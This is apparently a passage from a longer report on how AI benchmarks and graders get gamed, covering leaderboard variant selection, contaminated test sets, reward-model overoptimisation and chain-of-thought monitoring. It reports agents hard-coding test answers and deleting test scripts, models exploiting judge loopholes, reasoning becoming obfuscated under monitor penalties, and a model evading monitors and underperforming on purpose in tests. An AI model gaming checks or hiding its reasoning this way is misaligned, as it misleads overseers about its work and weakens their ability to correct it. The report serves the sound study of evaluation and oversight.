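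Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. Their rules did not specifically forbid this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

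The released Maverick was probably better than 32nd place suggests. The Decoder notes that score differences on the leaderboard were often small, and that some older systems ranked above widely used Claude models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release, based on many benchmarks. Still, the score that Meta advertised measured a different model.

### What 27 attempts can do

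In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed data on about two million Arena votes and 243 models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. A developer could test private variants under anonymous labels and choose which one to publish. The team found that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the months before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

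To measure how much luck alone could change a score, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two variants of a larger model, both of which had looked good enough to release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who may publish the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. By the same arithmetic as in the best-of-ten example, the top scorer among 27 equally good variants would look about 22 points better than it was. Nobody would have trained on a single vote. (Meta's private scores are not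 public, so this is only an illustration.)

The team's simulated gains are much larger, but they conflict. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the body gives about 50 points from testing twenty. If the variants' scores were equally spread out in both cases, testing more variants would produce a larger gain, so the two figures must assume different spreads. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from twenty requires about 27. Arena objects that the team chose this spread arbitrarily, and neither gain was measured on the actual leaderboard.

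Arena estimates that picking the best-scoring variant adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. This is plausible if each variant gets 3,000 votes, because the standard error is then about 6 points and the best of 50 equally good variants would gain around 14 points by chance.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides count different gains. Arena's estimate covers the gain from luck, while the variants in the simulation also differ in true strength, so part of the gain there comes from finding a variant that voters really prefer. Arena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best models. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

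Whether choosing the top-scoring variant improves quality depends on how well votes reflect quality. Voters may well have preferred the chatty Maverick for its style, just as ChatGPT users liked the flattering GPT-4o. A developer who picks the most popular of 27 variants favours the same traits that training on votes would favour, though less efficiently. This kind of selection can also make rankings unfair. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could pick from several variants while the rival submitted only one.

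### Votes and prompts as training data

Private testing also gives developers data, because they can collect the prompts that Arena sends to models running on their servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

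Other causes were under the operators' control. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with up to 3.3% for a Reka model. The operators had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows.

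Old prompts are useful to a developer because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts the team collected in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January, so a developer with one month's prompts has already seen part of the next month's test.

To measure the effect of training on such data, the team then fine-tuned the same small model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The team also tested each version on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

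| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The training clearly improved something specific to Arena-style prompts. But MMLU measures knowledge rather than conversation, so the model may still have become better at chatting in general. Everyday requests collected outside Arena would have provided a better independent test.

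Arena disputes the 112% figure because ArenaHard is a fixed set with no human votes. Singh and colleagues anticipate this objection by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. That correlation describes models in general and may be weaker for a model trained on Arena data, since training on a measure tends to break such relationships. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, in only 1,300 training steps per version, a mix rich in data from a test's usual source raised the test score a lot without a broad gain in ability.

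### What Arena changed

Arena (2026) set out its current rules on 30 April 2026. A developer can now get a listing shortly before its model is publicly available, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule would have applied to a case like Maverick's.

Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes after release. Fresh votes work as a holdout against lucky selection because they played no part in choosing the variant. They remove the luck completely only if Arena drops the earlier votes, and Arena does not state whether it does. If it keeps them, a variant that gained 11 points from luck over 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 more will still have a combined score about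 5 points too high.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither rule. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing, so someone looking at the leaderboard can't tell whether a top score came from one attempt or from thirty. Arena also still gives developers of unreleased models conversation data to help them improve those models.

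### Hidden puzzles and the Opus 4.5 correction

Arena relies on new prompts from its visitors to keep the test fresh. Another approach is to write a fixed set of tasks and keep some of them secret. ARC-AGI, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid.

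The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has four sets of tasks, as eWeek reports:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | Not published |
| Private evaluation | 120 | Not published |

Testing a commercial model over the internet means sending the tasks to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. It is therefore worth keeping a second hidden set out of such tests. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) showed semi-private scores on the live leaderboard and planned to score the final entries once on the private set, after submissions had closed. Contestants could adjust their programs in response to the semi-private scores but not the private ones.

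ARC Prize also calibrated the three evaluation sets to within about one percentage point of each other in difficulty. A model that does much better on the public set than on the semi-private one has therefore probably seen the public tasks, or its developer has tuned it to them. Without calibration, the gap could mean that the semi-private tasks were harder.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how independent testing on held-out tasks helps when a developer makes a mistake. Anthropic first reported that it had trained the model only on the public training set of the older ARC-AGI-1, and it published a chart of scores on the public test set. On 24 November 2025 it corrected both. It had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets, so the chart showed results on tasks from the same pool as the training data. Anthropic replaced the chart with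 scores that the ARC Prize Foundation had measured on the semi-private set, which Anthropic had not used in training.

The correction took little work because an uncontaminated measurement already existed. That measurement doesn't rule out a subtler effect. Practice on hundreds of public puzzles may teach a model the habits of the people who write them, which would also help it on hidden puzzles by the same writers, though it would still have to solve puzzles it hasn't seen.

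AIME, another benchmark in the same system card, had no hidden set. It is a school mathematics competition whose questions and solutions circulate on the internet. Anthropic had tried to remove test material from the training data, partly by dropping any document that shared more than 40% of its sequences of 20 word fragments with a test. Rephrased AIME questions and model-written answers still got through. On one question, Claude Opus 4.5 made a mistake partway through and reached a sum that comes to 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237, which it had apparently memorised.

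### Hiding tasks that are broken

SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark from Scale AI, also has a hidden part. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are in the public part and 1,134 are not. The tasks come from the histories of real software projects. A model gets a description of a change, edits the code, and passes if its version satisfies tests it cannot see. According to devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*, Scale AI used proprietary code and code under restrictive licences because model developers were less likely to have trained on it.

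OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 because scores on an older version increasingly reflected how much of that older test a model had seen during training, according to its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

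OpenAI's auditors first used an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. They then examined these in two ways. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and this process found 249 (34.1%). The auditors sorted the faults into four types:

- Tests that demand details the description never mentions, such as a particular way of writing the code.
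- Descriptions that leave out requirements a programmer couldn't reasonably guess.
- Descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour.
- Tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes.

Only the last type makes a task too easy, and the researchers found it in 4.1% of the benchmark. The other broken tasks, about 23% of the benchmark, tend to mark correct work as wrong. A model that solved every task except these would score about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that a good programmer would probably fail. It may have guessed well or known something about the original solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

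Comparing public and hidden scores could help separate real ability from exposure to the answers. OpenAI reports no scores on the hidden tasks. Anthropic's system card lists a score of 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and gives the benchmark's size as 1,865 tasks, but doesn't specify which tasks the model attempted.

Hidden scores would not have revealed the faulty tasks. Both of OpenAI's percentages are shares of the 731 public tasks, so the audit apparently didn't cover the others. Scale AI built the whole benchmark from project histories in much the same way, so there is little reason to expect fewer faults in the tasks outsiders can't inspect. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes another audit of the benchmark, in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable, and a report to the maintainers that got no reply. Secrecy may even help faults last longer, because outsiders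 can't report problems with tasks they haven't seen.

A benchmark's makers can check hidden tasks before using them. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public independently solved each ARC-AGI-2 task that made it into the benchmark, including the private ones.

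## Experiments that train models against automated graders

Nobody outside Meta could tell how much choosing among 27 variants had inflated Maverick's score, because that would have taken a second, trustworthy score for every variant. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can get that second score by choosing a grader, treating its scores as the truth and keeping it out of training. They train the model against a weaker grader and use the first one to measure how the model's quality changes.

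### A gold grader and its imitations

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the problem measurable in this way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models that learn from choices between two answers. Collecting enough human choices was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Each of these proxies imitated the gold model imperfectly, much as an ordinary reward model imperfectly imitates its human raters.

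The team then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training uses the proxy's scores to update the language model's weights. Either way, the gold model scored the results but did not influence them.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results on a single prompt are erratic. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it highly. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises, peaks and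 then falls as the number of answers grows, while the proxy score keeps rising.

Two formulas fit the gold curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold model's scores. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the language model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after optimisation, where KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient α sets how much the model gains from moving, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks.

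For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If n is 10, it comes to 2.303 − 0.9 = 1.403, so d is 1.18. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic. The gold score is then 1.18 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.18) = 0.83. The same calculation for other values of n gives this curve:

| Answers the proxy chooses from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
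| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here. Beyond that point, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. If a developer also used this proxy as the release test, the version chosen from 60,000 answers would score highest, although its true gain is a third smaller than the peak gain.

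Luck alone can't make the gold score rise and then fall. In the best-of-ten example, the winner was worse than its score suggested, but choosing it did no harm. The OpenAI team attributes the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, which a discount calibrated on ordinary answers would not correct.

The team chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The new results served as a holdout, and the formula predicted them well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

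Several other findings bear on how far a developer can push a grader:

- Larger proxies tolerated more optimisation, and β fell smoothly as they grew.
- Proxies that had learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.
- A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is a common safeguard, worked only like stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score available at a given distance, though the team thinks this result may depend on its training settings.
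- If a developer splits the same distance into k rounds and trains a new proxy on fresh comparisons for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a gain of β d ln k. The team derived this under simplifying assumptions and left the test to others.

The main limitation is that the gold model was itself a reward model. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and this experiment can't detect that kind of error because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. In real training, the gap between score and quality includes both this error and the kind the experiment measures.

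### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The reinforcement learning formula has also held up for training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The study also tried correcting for answer length, a familiar flaw in graders. This changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Removing a known flaw from a grader therefore doesn't make it safe to optimise against without limit.

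The 2022 paper had found no clean rule for how much preference data a proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, starting from a simple model of the problem. Suppose the quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and carries no information about the rest. The best anyone can do with the data is therefore to find the best of those 2M answers, and the best of many bell-curve draws rises only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Only a fraction p of the answers will be relevant to any one prompt, so the limit on the gain is

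σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

The gain is also at most σ√(2K), where K is the model's KL divergence from its starting point. The smaller of the two limits applies, so increasing K far beyond ln(pM) brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

With σ = 1, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand relevant comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much labelling raises the limit by 38%.

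Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score each proxy could produce on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 57% for a straight line. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't distinguish the two forms, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's preference. The team simulated optimisation by selecting and reweighting answers the starting model had already written, so they haven't shown that the rule holds when training changes the weights.

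The team found each peak by looking at the gold scores. A developer who has only the proxy scores sees them rise and can't tell where the peak was without an independent score. Collecting more preference data moves the peak slowly but doesn't remove the need for that score.

### Auditing a judge before training starts

Some AI graders are known to accept answers that have almost no content, merely claim to be correct, or imitate an instruction to the grader. Anyone can find such flaws by giving the grader bad answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which flaw a model will exploit first during training and whether a developer can predict it.

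Their reasoning is that training can reinforce a type of bad answer only if the model sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates by the number of answers the model writes per training step, which was 256, and call the result exposure:

exposure = 256 × (how often the model writes the type) × (how often the judge accepts it)

In one run, the starting model wrote answers that claimed authority 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted 61% of them. It wrote answers that asserted a justification without giving one 0.59% of the time, and the judge accepted 90% of them. That gave 3.3 rewarded answers per step for the first type and 1.4 for the second. The model exploited the first type, even though the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

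The team trained a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges in turn. Before each run, the team measured how often the judge accepted each of 14 types of bad answer on 471 problems, and sampled the starting model 4,000 times to see how often it wrote each type. During training, the judge was the only source of reward. An independent rule-based checker, hidden from the model, scored answers against the known solutions and agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 answers.

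Before any extra training, the model almost never wrote these answers, with only 19 of 174,760 responses falling into any of the 14 types. Runs that started from this model showed no exploitation, so the team first trained it briefly on examples that included the bad answers. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated the shares so that every type appeared at all three levels. This let the team separate the effect of the model's initial tendency to write each type of answer from the effect of the judge's flaws, which could vary together in ordinary training.

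Models learned to exploit the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how well each measure, taken before training, predicted what the model would exploit. AUROC here measures how well exploited types are separated from unexploited ones.

| Measure | Runs where it ranked the first exploited type top | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
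| Model's habit alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank types | 0.379 |

The acceptance rate alone separates most dangerous flaws from harmless ones, so adding exposure raises the AUROC only a little. Exposure helps much more when the developer needs to know which flaw comes first.

In ten further runs the team recorded its predictions before training. Six started from models with only two planted types, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure predicted the right one every time. In the other four, a fixed rule rejected one type of bad answer, as if the developer had patched the judge. Exposure predicted correctly in three of these and the acceptance rate in none. When the team blocked the type the model had exploited in an earlier run, the model found another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before in runs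 of 300 steps.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit because it describes the model at the start of training. In six runs, a second type of exploit became common later, and in each the judge accepted it more readily than the first.

All the exploitation also occurred on problems that the starting model rarely solved. The training method, GRPO, rewards an answer according to how it compares with the model's seven other attempts at the same problem. On an easy problem most attempts pass, so an accepted cheat does not stand out. On a hard problem a cheat may be the only success, and it then carries about 2.6 times as much weight. Developers like to train on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where a flawed judge does the most damage.

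Vetting a judge by how well its verdicts match the correct ones can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. One judge scored 97.9% on ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge it was developed from scored 93.3%, and the model exploited it in one run. Ordinary answers contain very little of the strange text that a model can discover during training.

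Suppose a developer also uses the exploited judge for the release decision. The starting model solved about 17% of the hard problems. If training leaves it writing only one type of empty answer, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, the release test will show a pass rate of 60% when the true rate is zero. The judge has the same flaws it had when the developer approved it, but the model now produces the answers that the judge wrongly accepts. An audit done before training is therefore out of date by the end of it, and the developer would have to repeat the audit on the release candidate's answers.

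The evidence comes from one small model, one training method and 14 types of bad answer that other researchers had already catalogued. This kind of audit can't rank loopholes that nobody has listed, and a stronger model may find some of those. Planting examples is also an artificial way to give a model bad habits, although the runs with fewer planted examples gave the same result.

### The Gaia2 verifier

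A model at Meta found an unlisted loophole. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone, where an agent reads messages, books cabs and edits calendars. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a sequence of correct actions that human annotators wrote. Details like the identity of an email have to match exactly. For free text, such as the body of a message, a language model judges whether the agent's version means the same as the annotator's.

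This mixture is far more accurate than a model judge alone. On 450 runs that people had marked by hand, the team compared the two:

| Grader | Agreement with people | Share of its passes that were correct | Share of correct runs it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2 verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

When Meta's team used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fool it on search tasks. The agent packed its reply to the user with increasingly complicated code-like text, which overwhelmed the model judge and led it to accept wrong answers.

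Search tasks were the weak point because the only action they require that changes anything is sending the answer, so almost the whole score depended on the model judge. On other tasks, an agent must also use the right tools the right number of times, on the right items and in the right order, and it can't pass those checks with clever text.

The team fixed this by adding a second check on the style of the text, which is the same for every task and doesn't depend on the answer. In follow-up experiments, the check stopped this exploit and the team saw no further reward hacking. Froger and colleagues also test the verifier by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that they know should or shouldn't matter, and checking that its verdict changes only when it should. These tests take little effort and are worth running after every change, but they cover only the faults that someone thought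 of. A throwaway training run is also a useful test of a grader, because reinforcement learning can expose unexpected faults, as it did here.

The verifier's designers recommend it for both benchmarking and training, but a developer who uses it for both should be careful with the resulting score. A figure like 99% describes the kinds of behaviour in the hand-marked sample, and training changes the agent's behaviour. The agent can also learn to satisfy the style check once it is part of the reward. It would be cleaner to train with the repaired verifier and have people mark a sample of the final candidate's passes, especially on tasks where the verifier relies mainly on its model judge.

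### Hidden unit tests and model judges as detectors

In programming, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, and the usual safeguard against cheating is to hide some of them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well this works in *EvilGenie*. They didn't train any models, but gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, the visible tests with their answers, and the script that ran them, so it could easily cheat by copying the answers into its program or rewriting the script. The team held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

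The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. The team looked for cheating with hidden tests, several model judges and a check for edits to the test files, and people reviewed the flagged cases. It distinguished reward hacks, such as hard-coded answers, from heuristics, which are shortcuts that work for many inputs without solving the problem. One heuristic is to return 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right.

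On the 145 problems with sound tests, the three agents made 435 submissions. Converted from the published percentages, the counts are:

| What the submission was | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests, failed a hidden one | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Correct program, but the agent deleted the test script afterwards | 5 | 0 | 0 |

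Passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones is a sign of cheating. Nine programs did this, but four of them were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests therefore identified only five of the 36 hacks and heuristics.

Most of the others escaped detection because they failed even the visible tests, and test results alone don't distinguish a failed cheat from a failed honest attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 30 of the 31 heuristics, and 24 of these failed the tests they were meant to pass.

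Three heuristics passed all the tests, because the hidden tests were a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. If a shortcut is right on 90% of the inputs that the test writers chose, it has a 35% chance of passing ten hidden tests (0.9^10). More tests of the same kind would help, but tests from a different writer would help more. In the last case, Gemini removed the time limit from the test script. The program it submitted was correct, so the hidden tests did not reveal the edit.

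The model judges did much better. They read the submitted program instead of its results, so their verdicts didn't depend on whether the cheating had worked. On the sound problems, GPT-5 caught every case of cheating and raised one false alarm, while two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no mistakes. On the other nine problems, which had defective tests, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms.

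This comparison favours the judges somewhat. People reviewed only the 27 submissions that looked suspicious, plus some spot checks, and the team assumed that the rest were honest, so any cheating that the judges and the other automatic checks missed would count as an honest attempt. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges much less reliable on large software projects. Their result does fit the figures they quote from Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4. On a set of tasks that invite cheating, hidden tests flagged 5% of runs and classifiers flagged 14%.

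Hidden tests look more useful for checking whether a pass means that the program works, which is mostly what a release gate is for. Among the submissions that passed the visible tests, at least 12 were wrong or too slow, and the hidden tests caught nine of them. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the visible tests on 48% of the problems and all the tests on 44%, and it solved 42% honestly. Hiding some of the tests therefore removed about two-thirds of the inflation in the pass rate, without anyone having to decide what counts as cheating.

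In the nine problems with defective tests, most tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, and some expected a wrong answer. The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the sound ones. A developer who trains on such tasks, or on the similar ones in SWE-bench Pro, would reward the model for cheating and penalise honest solutions, so fixing the training tests may prevent more hacking than better detectors would catch.

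In the same experiments, newer Anthropic models cheated less than older ones. The team warns that this may reflect the benchmark rather than the models, because models have less reason to cheat on a fixed set of problems as they solve more of them. The cheating could be moving to harder work. A release test for reward hacking therefore has to include tasks the candidate can't easily solve, or a low cheating rate will be weak evidence that the model doesn't cheat.

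For a release gate, the two detectors work best in sequence. Hidden tests can screen every submission because they take little compute and text in a program's comments can't change their results. A judge can then read the programs that pass, and a sample of those that fail if the developer also wants to know how often the model tries to cheat. The judges in EvilGenie performed well against models that had never been trained to get past them. If a developer adds the judge's verdict to the reward, the judge may no longer perform as well, as happened with the first version of Meta's verifier.

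## Training on a safety check: two OpenAI experiments

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, a coding model is easy to catch if it writes down its plan to rig the tests. In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment that took away some of a model's reward whenever the monitor caught it doing this.

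### Penalising the intention to cheat

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a coding model on tasks where it could cheat. The model lost reward when a monitor detected bad intent in its chain of thought. It kept misbehaving, but the monitor detected less of it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, cite the experiment as evidence that such penalties can fail to suppress reward hacking and can lead to obfuscated reasoning.

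As in the first section's detector example, the penalty had reduced the number of flags without ending the behaviour that triggered them. A developer who spoils an ordinary release test this way can write a new one. Replacing a chain-of-thought monitor is harder, because developers also rely on the reasoning text to catch misbehaviour after release. OpenAI therefore adopted a policy of not grading chains of thought when training reasoning models. People may still read the monitor's reports and fix the loophole the model was exploiting, but the monitor's verdict isn't used in the reward.

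### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had broken this policy without noticing. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated scan found graders with access to the chain of thought in some training runs. The affected models, all already released, were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

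Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read a draft and published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI had found that giving the graders access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards they gave, and that the models' scores on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

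This rules out a large effect, but the reviewer describes a small one that both checks would miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories (complete attempts at a task), and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of the model's trajectories, so the penalty would have applied to 15 trajectories in every million. (The reviewer's figure is 150, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The model could have learned to leave out those remarks while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

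So few examples could still teach a model something if the training run was large enough, but OpenAI keeps its size secret. The reviewer guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens (word fragments), in which case 15 in a million is about 150 million tokens. OpenAI ran experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a chain of thought, and all but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The reviewer finds the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions of a bad motive might be more sensitive to training.

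The reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such admissions at roughly 3%, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Even if the models did learn this, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions, because a model would still have to reason about how to carry them out. The developer would mainly lose evidence about what the model wants, which matters a good deal in deciding whether to release it.

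Anthropic made a similar mistake in its own training. Redwood's larger worry is that if companies can't reliably follow a simple rule about what a grader sees, outsiders have less reason to trust their safety assessments, and that this will matter more as models become more capable.

### The September rule and a model that is harder to read

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety of the training process. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders, which set the reward, should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also recommends live monitoring, separate from grading, that can alert a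 person on call to what a model is doing and pause the training run.

The rule is a recommendation, and it covers only reinforcement learning. Training can also affect the chain of thought in other ways. Wong and colleagues cite research from 2026 suggesting that penalising a model for what a monitor flags can make its reasoning less revealing, even if the monitor has access only to the model's output. Redwood's reviewer adds that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, so a new model could inherit an older one's unrevealing style. The reviewer thinks either effect could easily matter more than the accident did.

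By then OpenAI already had a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. In December 2025 it had found that reinforcement learning, at the scale it was using, did not appear to reduce monitorability by much. But the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

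OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its own chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it asked for evasion, and it has found no sign of reasoning hidden within ordinary text. Still, the tests show that the model is able to evade monitoring, which is a reason to put less weight on a clean report from a monitor.

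OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two imperfect proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. This ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the model's architecture. The second is how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains, which both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up, and they do not blame graders for the decline. Even if a company followed the September rule perfectly, it would at best slow this trend.

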